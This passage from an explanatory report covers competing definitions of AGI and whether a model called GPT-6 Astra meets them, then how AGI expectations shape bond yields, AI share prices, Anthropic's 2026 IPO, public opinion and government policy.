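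*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its score covers ten broad abilities from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence, each weighted 10%, so 100% means AGI.

| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
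| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing and speech | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The total rose by 30 points in 29 months, and a straight line through the two scores would reach 100% in early 2029. But memory storage stayed at zero, so the total could keep rising for years without ever reaching 100%.

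The total also depends on how the scores are combined. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weighting gives a system nine points for being 90% as fast as required, even if it can't retain anything it learns. He doubts that such a system should be called generally intelligent. If Hendrycks and colleagues had multiplied the ten scores instead of adding them, GPT-5 would have scored zero. If they had left out memory storage, it would have scored 63%. These methods are all defensible, but they give very different estimates of how far away AGI is.

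The scored definition does have the advantage of taking its ten abilities from an existing theory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that this prevents anyone from quietly dropping one after seeing how a system performs. It also finds the definition unclear on whether a system may wait for a person to prompt it. The charter, by contrast, explicitly requires autonomy.

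At the permissive end, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in Nature, in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that AGI had already arrived. They assumed that people have general intelligence and proposed judging machines by the kind of evidence we accept from people. They described three tiers of evidence, which Johnson explains in a University of California summary: adequate conversation and basic literacy; expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields; and revolutionary scientific discovery. They didn't require the third because hardly any person achieves it. They judged that leading language models had met the first two and concluded that by reasonable standards some artificial systems are generally intelligent, as quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*.

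The research firm Forrester defines AGI in four stages. The first, "competent AGI", works in a specific domain under close supervision. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* says that Astra has reached this stage, though it only just passed the threshold on two of the three criteria. This stage is far from the "highly autonomous" system in the charter's definition.

Astra therefore passes some of these definitions and fails others.

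| Definition | Does Astra meet it? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Not shown: it scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of multi-step office workflows |
| $100 billion in profit | Not so far: OpenAI's cash outflow could reach $45 billion in 2026 |
| *Levels of AGI*, emerging | Yes, as ChatGPT did in 2023 |
| *Levels of AGI*, competent | Arguable: strong on many tasks, weak at learning over months |
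| Hendrycks and colleagues | Almost certainly not, because of memory storage |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes, as earlier models did |
| Forrester, first stage | Yes, according to Forrester |

The entry for Hendrycks and colleagues is an inference from GPT-5's score of zero on memory storage. GPT-5 got that score even though ChatGPT could already save notes about its users, and Forrester found that Astra loses what it learns in a session when the session ends. A model with no points for memory storage can score at most 90% overall.

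TechTrenches observes that OpenAI's launch materials did not include GDPval, the company's own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. GDPval may be the test most relevant to the charter. A high score would not have proved that Astra could do those jobs, because GDPval consists of single tasks, but it would have been more relevant than another mathematics score.

### Who has moved the goalposts?

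Sceptics accuse developers of lowering the bar for AGI, or of dropping the term when it becomes inconvenient. In August 2025, days after GPT-5 had disappointed people, Altman told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term". Thirteen months later Brockman, OpenAI's president, welcomed the AGI era. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Claims We’re in the ‘AGI Era’ With Release of GPT-6 Astra* suggests that OpenAI plays the term down when rivals advance and uses it when the company has something to sell, and notes that OpenAI was preparing to list its shares. The term is vague, and a kinder explanation is that Altman had long thought so and Brockman disagreed with him.

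In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman proposed that AI would count as AGI if it could start a technology company and build it to a value of $1 billion. He asked Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, when that would be possible. "I think we've achieved AGI," Huang answered, adding that Fridman hadn't required the company to stay that valuable. Fortune (2026) points out that few AI researchers accept this definition. In September, without defining AGI, Huang announced that it had arrived with Astra and promised 400,000 more Nvidia chips. TechSpot adds that he had recently called the milestone senseless.

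Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make the same complaint about the argument in Nature in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They say AGI originally meant flexible, robust competence in unfamiliar situations, and that others have weakened it to mean high scores on known tests. Their strongest point is that the same output can come from different processes. In one study, language models often rated news sources much as people did, but stayed confident where people withheld judgment for lack of evidence. Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite small productivity gains as a sign that AGI hasn't arrived, even though they object to defining AGI by its economic value and businesses can take years to make good use of a capable system.

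Developers answer that critics raise the bar after each success. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that the field used to redraw the line between people and machines whenever a program crossed it, as with chess and Go. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, told Musser that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence. Agüera y Arcas regards generality and ability as separate, because a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models were general but barely articulate. In the Nature article, Chen and colleagues call it dogmatic to defend hypotheses that "retreat before each new success".

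Forrester accuses Marcus, who co-wrote the definition with Hendrycks and colleagues, of then shifting the debate to ten harder requirements from a bet. The order of events doesn't support this, because Marcus made the bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage at the end of 2024 and the definition appeared in October 2025. Forrester is right that some of the tasks are too hard for a test of AGI. They include writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel, which hardly any well-educated adult could do.

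In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) accepted that Astra was probably a genuine advance and felt vindicated that it built symbolic models of the games it played. But he denied that success on ARC-AGI proved AGI, and said the key question was how robust the new ability was. A few days later he shared a ten-point definition of AGI and judged that Astra met one or two of the points.

The fairest way to handle both complaints is to give more weight to standards that people set before they saw the results. Hendrycks and colleagues published theirs almost a year before Astra, and the charter is older. Brockman gave no standard that anyone could check. Marcus's bet does qualify, however hard its tasks are. He loses if AI can do eight of its ten tasks by the end of 2027, and when Astra came out he knew of no system that had done any of them.

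## How expectations of AGI reach investors

A claim that AGI is near can raise a company's value years before anyone can check it, because investors buy shares for the profits they expect. For the claim to turn into profits, the capability has to arrive, customers have to pay for it, the company has to win their business from its rivals, and money has to be left over after the company has paid for chips, staff and interest. Bad news about any of these lowers the share price, so a fall in AI shares doesn't necessarily mean that investors have lost faith in the technology.

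An invented example shows how much a small chance of AGI can matter. Suppose investors give an AI company a 10% chance of building AGI and being worth $10 trillion, and a 90% chance of remaining an ordinary software business worth $0.5 trillion:

0.10 × $10 trillion + 0.90 × $0.5 trillion = $1.45 trillion

More than two-thirds of this value comes from an outcome that investors consider unlikely. If a disappointing model lowers investors' estimate of the chance of AGI to 7%, the company is worth about $1.17 trillion, a fifth less, although its current revenue hasn't changed. A delay has a similar effect. If the estimate stays at 10% but investors expect AGI three years later than before, a discount rate of 10% a year cuts the $10 trillion to about $7.5 trillion and the company's value to $1.2 trillion.

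Outsiders can't infer investors' beliefs from the price. A fall to $1.17 trillion could also mean that investors still give AGI a 10% chance but now think the ordinary business is worth less than $0.2 trillion. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) adds that AI could raise share prices by speeding up growth or lower them by threatening human survival. Even the effect of faster growth on share prices is unclear, because faster growth would also raise the rate at which investors discount future profits.

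### Interest rates as a gauge of what investors expect

Government bonds avoid some of these problems because their payments don't depend on which AI company wins. In January 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used them to ask whether investors expected transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. People have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them much richer or to kill everyone, so borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract savings. But interest rates after inflation were low on loans of 30 to 50 years. Either investors thought transformative AI was unlikely in that period, or they were badly underestimating it.

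The argument uses a standard economic relationship, which in a simple form is:

real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of extinction + θ × growth

Here θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. Chow and colleagues define the good version of transformative AI as one that raises global growth above 30% a year. If θ is 1, raising growth from 2% to 30% would add 28 percentage points to the interest rate. Using inflation-linked bonds and surveys from 89 countries, they found that higher growth expectations go with higher long-term real rates.

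The 28-point figure applies only if investors are certain, and a 10% chance would have a far smaller effect. If a bond makes a single payment in 30 years, that payment would be worth almost nothing to its owner after decades of 30% growth, or after human extinction. A 10% chance of either should therefore lower the bond's price by about 10%, which raises its yield, the yearly return to someone who buys it now, by only about 0.35 percentage points. A 50% chance would raise the yield by 2.3 points. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors were not confident of AGI, but weak evidence that they ruled out a 10% chance, like the one that supplied most of the company's value in the example.

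The Marginal Revolution blog post *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth brings new goods as well as more of the old ones, people may still want to save. For example, someone who expects medicine to offer an extra 50 years of healthy life has a good reason to save for it.

### Bond yields around 30 model releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) tests how bond investors respond to news about AI. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. It measures how yields on US government bonds changed from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after it, and repeats the analysis with 15 days on each side. To check whether chance could explain the results, it also compares these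 changes with those around random dates, picked 5,000 times.

Yields fell, although the simple interest-rate argument predicts that good news about AI will raise them. The average fall exceeded 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and yields were still lower six weeks after the release. The fall usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, possibly because some outsiders had early access to the models. After correcting for the number of bonds they tested, Andrews and Farboodi found that chance would produce a change this large about 4% of the time in the shorter window and 13% of the time in the longer one.

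The paper then divided the releases according to whether forecasters on Metaculus moved their predicted date for AGI earlier or later. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier, but showed no significant change around the 13 where it moved later. The pattern also appeared in the 2025 releases alone, though less precisely. This is encouraging because the first version of the paper used releases from 2023 and 2024, so the 2025 releases were new data. But there were so many releases in 2025 that their windows overlapped heavily, which makes it hard to separate one model's effect from the next.

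If everyone had the same income and investments, falling yields would mean that investors had become more pessimistic about growth or had come to think extreme outcomes, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, were less likely. The size of the fall makes this hard to believe. Each release would have had to lower investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points, or 2.9 points over 30 releases. Their estimate would have had to be at least 2.9% in 2022, and then lose most of its value while AI improved rapidly.

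Economists have proposed several other explanations:

- AI may enrich shareholders while workers, who hold safer savings, expect to earn less and therefore save more. In a model by Caleb Maresca, which Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) summarizes, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero.
- Gains from AI may go mainly to wealthy households, which save much of any extra income. Their savings would push up bond prices and lower yields.
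- Faster growth would bring in more tax and make US government debt safer, as Hanno Lustig argues with Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. But Andrews and Farboodi found no strong change in the price of insurance against a US default.

In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Björkegren found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download. The explanation based on wealthy shareholders could account for this, since freely available models leave less profit for the companies that build them.

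*Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) examines why estimates of the long-run real interest rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. Over three-day windows around AI releases, the estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points, so the rise doesn't seem to reflect expectations of faster growth from AI. The study uses the same approach to choosing dates as Andrews and Farboodi, so it isn't fully independent confirmation. Together, the studies suggest that investors take AI news seriously, but nobody can yet convert bond yields into a probability of AGI.

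Andrews and Farboodi also found no consistent change in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, or in Nvidia's share price around the releases. Investors usually know that a new model is coming, so its release should move share prices only if the model is better or worse than they expected.

### Why AI shares fell in 2025 and 2026

Most of the large falls in AI shares had little to do with whether models were still improving.

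| Date | Fall | Main doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2025 | Nvidia, 17% | Competition and demand for chips |
| 19 August 2025 | Nasdaq, about 1.5% | Capability and returns for customers |
| 5 November 2026 | S&P 500, 4.4% | Limits on data centres, financing |
| 20 November 2026 | Nasdaq, 5.3% | Spending, debt, Nvidia's leadership |

In January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss of any company up to then. DeepSeek had said that the final training run for R1's underlying model cost less than $6 million, and investors feared that AI developers would need fewer chips and face cheaper competitors. Nvidia's shares fell even though a cheap reasoning model was a sign of progress in AI capability. They reached a new record that June.

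The August 2025 fall came after GPT-5's disappointing launch and a remark by Altman that investors were overexcited about AI. Newspapers also linked it to *The GenAI Divide*, a report from MIT's NANDA project, which claimed that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. The report relied on 52 interviews, 153 survey responses and a review of public projects, which is weak evidence for such a precise claim. By its figures, only 20% of organisations had piloted a specialised business tool and 5% had put one into regular use, so a quarter of those that ran a pilot succeeded, and most of the "failures" had never run one. NANDA also develops the kind of AI agent technology that the report recommended. Even if correct, the report's figures would mainly show how well companies adopt AI, not how fast models improve.

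Doubts about capability played a visible part in the August fall, which was much the smallest of the four.

The autumn 2026 sell-off began soon after the Nasdaq's record high on 6 October. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 5 November, two days after the US midterm elections, the S&P 500 fell 4.4% and the Nasdaq entered a correction, meaning a drop of at least 10% from its peak. Voters had backed limits on data centres, and investors expected the new Congress to make building slower and more expensive. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (Reuters, 2026) cites an estimate by the bank UBS that pauses in construction could threaten about 30% of the US data-centre capacity expected to open in 2028. Such delays could eventually slow gains in AI capability by limiting training.

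Two weeks later the Nasdaq lost all its gains for the year. The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026) cites the election results, the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and doubts about whether AI spending would pay off. METR published its update on fast-growing time horizons that day.

By 25 November investors were also worried about new US tariffs and rising inflation, but debt was the more persistent concern. According to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026), the yield on some CoreWeave bonds rose to almost 18%, which means lenders saw a serious risk of not being repaid. Debt also magnifies losses for shareholders. If a company has $100 billion of data centres and owes $80 billion, a 10% fall in their value halves what its shareholders own. Shares in the server maker HPE fell 16.3% even though it raised its revenue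 forecast.

### The Anthropic listing

Anthropic sold shares to the public in the middle of this sell-off. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, published in the autumn, reports an expected valuation of more than double the May estimate of $965 billion. When Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October, some investors valued it at about $1.5 trillion, down from roughly $2 trillion a week earlier, according to the Reuters-based report *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). In the invented example, a fall of that size would mean the chance of AGI had dropped from about 16% to 11%. Finances are a more likely cause of the actual fall, because Anthropic had just given investors new financial details and AI shares were falling generally.

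Anthropic set the price at $83 a share, above its planned range of $70 to $78. On 19 November the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the listing price, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Anthropic and its founders sold about 980 million shares for about $81 billion, and other technology companies agreed to buy another $26 billion worth privately. The listing price valued Anthropic at around $1.5 trillion, and the same share count gives about $2 trillion at the opening price and $1.76 trillion at the close. Reported valuations differ because some count only existing shares, while others include shares that employees and lenders could receive later.

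Some of the demand for the shares was automatic, because index funds have to hold the shares in an index whatever their managers think of them. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) cites an estimate that these funds would buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year. On 25 November the price fell as low as $73.85, a third below the price of the first trade six days earlier.

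Anthropic's revenue had grown extremely fast, as the prospectus figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) show.

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $386 million | $2.98 billion |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $0.69 billion |

Anthropic also reported a total loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but about $72 billion of that came from an accounting rule. The company had raised money by selling notes that investors could exchange for shares. If a $1 billion note becomes exchangeable for shares worth $5 billion, the company records a $4 billion loss, even though it has paid no cash. Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June, plus $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*.

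Anthropic's spending commitments are a bigger financial risk. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted about $450 billion in cloud computing agreements over seven to ten years, most of which Anthropic can't cancel. Thezvi puts the total at roughly $800 billion, and Khaleej Times at nearly $900 billion. The totals probably differ because they include different contracts. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that one of the largest contracts is an agreement to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available.

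### What the prospectus promised

The prospectus made claims as large as those in executives' speeches. It said AI would "rapidly transform every sector of the global economy" and have a greater impact than industrialization or electricity. Mint reports that it effectively described a $40 trillion opportunity, based on the value of all knowledge work done worldwide in 2025. Anthropic could compete for all of that only if AI could do nearly all knowledge work, which is close to OpenAI's definition of AGI. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion at an annual rate, which is less than 0.2% of $40 trillion.

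thezvi concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Investors who bought the shares were therefore betting partly on the research feedback loop.

The prospectus differs from public statements mainly in its warnings. It says that revenue growth could slow and that AI could advance faster than the company's safety work or pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies have a strong reason to include such warnings because investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus. A US law that protects many corporate forecasts from such lawsuits doesn't cover a company's first public share sale. Brockman took much less legal risk when he told reporters that he personally thought AGI had arrived.

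The two kinds of statement can also differ on safety. At the opening of trading, Amodei promised to pace the training of AI systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe. thezvi interpreted the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. But the prospectus also disclosed a training delay, which suggests that Anthropic was willing to slow down a little on its own.

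### Is it a bubble?

In a bubble, people pay far more for an asset than its future income can justify, often because they expect to resell it for even more. The best argument that Anthropic's price was not a bubble is that ordinary business growth could support it, without AGI. If investors will pay 25 times a company's yearly profit, a fairly generous price for an established business, a value of $1.5 trillion requires a profit of $60 billion a year. If Anthropic kept 30% of its revenue as profit, it would need revenue of $200 billion a year, about three times its annual rate in the third quarter. It would get there in a year and a half if revenue grew 20% a quarter, and revenue grew 45% in the third quarter.

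Businesses are already paying for what the models can do. More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September, up from just over 950 a year earlier.

The weak point in this argument is the profit margin. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter was 11%, according to Bloomberg figures that thezvi cites. At that margin, a $60 billion profit would require about $545 billion in revenue, eight times the annualized third-quarter rate. Margins depend on how much rivals charge and how much Anthropic has to spend on training. If the $900 billion in computing commitments falls due over seven to ten years, Anthropic would owe between $90 billion and $130 billion a year, more than its current annual revenue.

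The revenue could also be less secure than it looks. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and most customers pay by usage, so they can cut back quickly. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, told NPR that nobody knows how fast businesses will adopt AI. He said radios went from about 10% of US homes to 90% within a decade, while washing machines took several decades.

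Critics also point to circular financing. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company that spends the money on its chips, the chipmaker records $10 billion in sales although no outside customer has paid for anything. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia bought Anthropic shares in the private sale and supply it with computing power or chips. These ties mean that trouble at one company can spread to its suppliers and investors, though they don't make Anthropic's own sales fictitious. The European Central Bank has warned that such links make AI debt harder to assess.

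Anthropic's price could therefore be reasonable while other companies' debts are not. Brad Gerstner of the investment firm Altimeter seemed to make this distinction when he requested $5 billion of Anthropic shares and reduced his firm's holdings in chips and data centres.

A technical stall would hurt the AGI part of a valuation most. In the invented example, if a stall cut the chance of AGI from 10% to 2%, the company would lose just over half its value even if it kept all its customers. Businesses could keep adopting existing models, and a developer might become more profitable for a while because it could spend less on training new ones. But rivals would have time to catch up and cut prices, so the higher profits might not last.

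Companies that borrowed to build data centres would be in more trouble, because they would still owe the money if demand for computing grew more slowly than they had planned. Continued progress might not protect them either, because new chips and more efficient models reduce what customers will pay to rent old chips, but not what the companies owe on them.

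## How repeated promises affect the public and governments

Voters and governments also act on predictions of AGI before anyone can check them. A minister may prepare for the wrong thing after believing a wrong date, or may not prepare at all after hearing too many of them. Surveys show fairly clearly what people think of AI and the companies that build it, but there is much less evidence on whether failed predictions have changed those opinions.

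### How a promise becomes an obligation

Developers make promises partly because they need money before they have a product. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) argues that expectations matter most at this stage, when nobody can yet show that a technology is useful but its developers must keep people investing. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) adds that expectations guide what people work on and whom they work with. A widely shared prediction can therefore help bring about what it predicts.

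The Dutch scholars Harro van Lente and Arie Rip described how promises become obligations. Researchers promise a result to win support. If funders and partners accept the promise, they plan around it, and the researchers have to deliver. Rivals come under pressure too, because their own funders will ask why they aren't pursuing the same thing. Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling became a schedule for the chip industry, and each company kept to the schedule because it expected the others to. On a smaller scale, Altman predicted in October 2025 that OpenAI would have an automated "research intern" by September 2026. This gave the company a deadline, which it said it had met.

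The Expectations Network, a group of researchers founded in 2002, notes that early hype often far exceeds what a technology eventually achieves. When a technology falls short, funders may withdraw, as the British government did after the Lighthill report. But development can continue after the excitement fades. Ruef and Markard (2010) found that this happened with fuel cells for buildings, because people still believed in the technology's long-term value.

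The consultancy Gartner describes this process with a popular curve, the "hype cycle", in which expectations rise quickly to a peak, fall into a "trough of disillusionment" and then climb to a plateau of useful adoption. But The Economist estimated in 2024 that only about a fifth of technologies go through the whole sequence, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never come out. The curve also has no units on either axis, so it is hard to prove wrong. After GPT-5, someone could have said that AI was entering the trough, and a year later that it was climbing out. Academic researchers were more cautious. The programme of a 2003 workshop, Expectations Network's *Expectations in Science & Technology*, listed the idea of a general cycle of hype and disappointment with a question mark.

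### When the public expects AGI

In the 2023 AIMS survey, a representative sample of Americans gave median estimates of two years until AGI and five until superintelligence, according to *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024). These medians exclude everyone who said the technology would never exist, so they overstate the public's confidence. Even so, the median date for AGI, about 2025, was decades earlier than the 2050 median of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts.

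Definitions probably explain part of the difference. Few people outside the field have a settled idea of what AGI means, and some may have been thinking of something like ChatGPT. But GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, an earlier US survey, also found that the public expected highly capable machines sooner than experts did, and the results were similar when it used the experts' own definition.

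Swedes seem more doubtful. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, surveyed 1,026 people and found that 82.6% expected AI to bring medical breakthroughs, while far fewer expected AGI. They warn that such doubts could lead a country to invest too little in safety.

Some Americans may think AI has already reached human level. In 2026 YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* asked people to compare AI's thinking with that of 13 public figures and with their own. The comparison with the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson was the only one in which more people rated AI worse than rated it better. The question was partly a joke, and the answers partly followed party loyalty, but they don't suggest that the public thinks AI has fallen short of what was promised.

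### Expected benefit and trust in the companies

People can expect powerful AI soon and still not want it. The table gives results from two 2026 surveys by the Pew Research Center. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the first, of 5,119 US adults on 17–23 February. The last row comes from the second, of 3,488 adults on 22–28 June, which SSRS summarised.

| Question | Answers |
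|---|---|
| AI's impact on society over the next 20 years | 16% positive, 40% negative, 31% equally both |
| AI's impact on "you, personally" over the next 20 years | 23% positive, 31% negative, 27% equally both |
| Speed at which AI is advancing | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly |
| Confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 8% a great deal or quite a bit, 25% some, 59% not too much or none |
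| Feelings about more AI in daily life | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited, 37% equally both |

In an AP-NORC poll in October, 64% of respondents said AI was developing "too fast", almost the same result on speed (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

Questions about company leaders get harsher answers. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and only 3% had a lot. Wording affects answers about danger even more. In the same poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 33% said yes when an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in October asked whether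 there was a "high risk" of extinction.

Experts are much more hopeful about AI than the public. In 2024 Pew put the same questions to 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts (Rossi, *When experts and the public see AI differently*, 2026). Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Only 15% of experts were more concerned than excited, compared with 51% of the public (*AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows*, 2025). The public was more hopeful about particular uses, with 44% expecting good effects on medical care but only 23% on jobs (The Next Web, 2026).

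The experts may know more about what AI can do, but people who dislike a technology rarely make a career of it, so some gap between the experts' views and the public's was inevitable. Pew asked whether AI would be good for the country. Someone who believes the hype and expects AI to take most office jobs within five years would say no, so KIRO 7 was wrong to take the results to mean that Americans "aren't buying the hype".

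### Do missed dates make people ignore later warnings?

People may start to ignore warnings after too many false alarms. Researchers have tested this "cry wolf" effect most thoroughly with tornado warnings. About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, and studies conflict on whether this makes people less likely to respond.

Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 across areas with different false-alarm rates. Tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people where the rate was one standard deviation higher, all else equal, which suggests that people had learned to ignore warnings. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 residents of the American Southeast and found that a county's false-alarm rate didn't predict whether people there said they would take shelter. Most people thought warnings were more accurate than they were. Deaths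 are a more objective measure than survey answers, but areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that put people at risk.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) ran an experiment that avoids both problems, though with much lower stakes. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a program that sometimes gave false alarms. Slightly reducing the false alarms did not significantly affect whether people followed the advice, but telling them the probability of frost made them more likely to follow it and improved their decisions. If this carries over to AI, forecasters would lose less trust by saying "a 20% chance by 2030" than by naming a year.

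People's responses to repeated tornado warnings may not show how they will respond to repeated AGI predictions. People in a high-risk area hear many tornado warnings and learn within about an hour whether each one was right. A predicted AGI date takes years to arrive, and even then people disagree about whether AGI has been achieved. An AGI prediction is also a promise to investors and a warning to workers, so a missed date may disappoint investors and relieve workers.

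Nobody appears to have tested directly whether missed AGI dates make people ignore later warnings. In the closest experiment, described in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to read either no forecast or one saying that AI would cause widespread job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060. People given the nearer dates were generally no more worried than those given 2060, and no more supportive of retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. Reading any forecast slightly raised concern about unemployment but didn't change views on policy.

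Only the 2060 forecast clearly raised worry about losing jobs within the next decade. The researchers suspect that people found the nearer dates harder to believe, ScienceBlog reports. That would fit a public tired of near-term predictions, but the experiment can't show this because it didn't remind participants of earlier predictions that had failed. With about 610 people in each group, chance alone could produce a difference of five or six percentage points on a yes-or-no question, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. The fieldwork also took place in March 2024, when AI models were much weaker.

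This result counts against the argument in the Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* that short timelines will increase support for AI laws. Warnings may even discourage people from acting. Infobae (2026) reports that the Stanford AI100 panel cites an experiment in which people who heard that AI replaces jobs became less willing to take part in politics.

Polling doesn't show a clear loss of trust after missed promises. Pew found that 59% of respondents had little or no confidence in AI companies in August 2024, and the share was the same in February 2026, after GPT-5's disappointing launch. The parties hardly differed in 2024, but 65% of Democrats now have little or no confidence, compared with 53% of Republicans. Missed dates would presumably have affected both parties.

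Most people may not have noticed the record of promises that AGI is near, because they remember their own expectations better than Musk's predictions. In March 2026, a slight majority of respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) said AI was developing faster than they had expected.

### How governments can err in both directions

A government deciding whether to prepare for AGI has to weigh the cost of preparing against the harm it would prevent:

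prepare if p × L > c

A measure to prepare for AGI is worth taking if it costs less than the damage it would prevent multiplied by the chance that AGI arrives in the period that matters. Suppose a measure costs €1 billion and would prevent €50 billion of damage. It is worth taking if that chance is above 2%, so a minister who lowers their estimate from 10% to 5% after a few missed dates should still go ahead. If the measure would prevent only €12 billion of damage, the threshold is about 8%, and the minister should cancel it after the same revision. A government that believes every announcement will buy too many measures with high thresholds, and one that dismisses them all will also skip measures that are worth taking even when the chance of AGI is low.

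In a budget debate on 20 May 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said the EU had once thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050, but "now we expect this to happen already next year". She said the EU's future budget would therefore have to respond fast (quoted in *President of European Commission expects human-level AI*). In November, 73 scientists asked her to withdraw the prediction (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025). The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, which published their letter, said she had relied on statements by Amodei, Huang and Altman (The National, 2025).

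The year she named is nearly over, and "approach human reasoning" is vague enough that her supporters could call the prediction correct. Her conclusion was more sensible than her evidence, because the next long-term EU budget starts in 2028 and a budget that can adapt is useful whether AI advances quickly or slowly. The risk is that officials will also use such dates to decide what the money is for. Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, argue that the Commission was letting the speculation of American executives shape its AI policy. The speech shows that a developer's date can enter a budget debate without being independently checked, but it doesn't show that the EU misspent any money as a result.

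Two White House officials made the opposite error after GPT-5 launched in August 2025. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, declared that "doomer" predictions of a rapid take-off to AGI had been wrong. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that had now effectively been disproved. One launch could not disprove these predictions, and GPT-5 was close to the long-run trend.

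State legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025. In March 2026 the White House published a national framework that focused on overriding state rules and included targeted federal measures to protect children, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash*. The administration had opposed broad AI regulation before GPT-5 came out, so disappointment with the model may have helped it argue for its position more than it shaped that position. Officials still clearly used the missed expectation to dismiss preparation for AGI.

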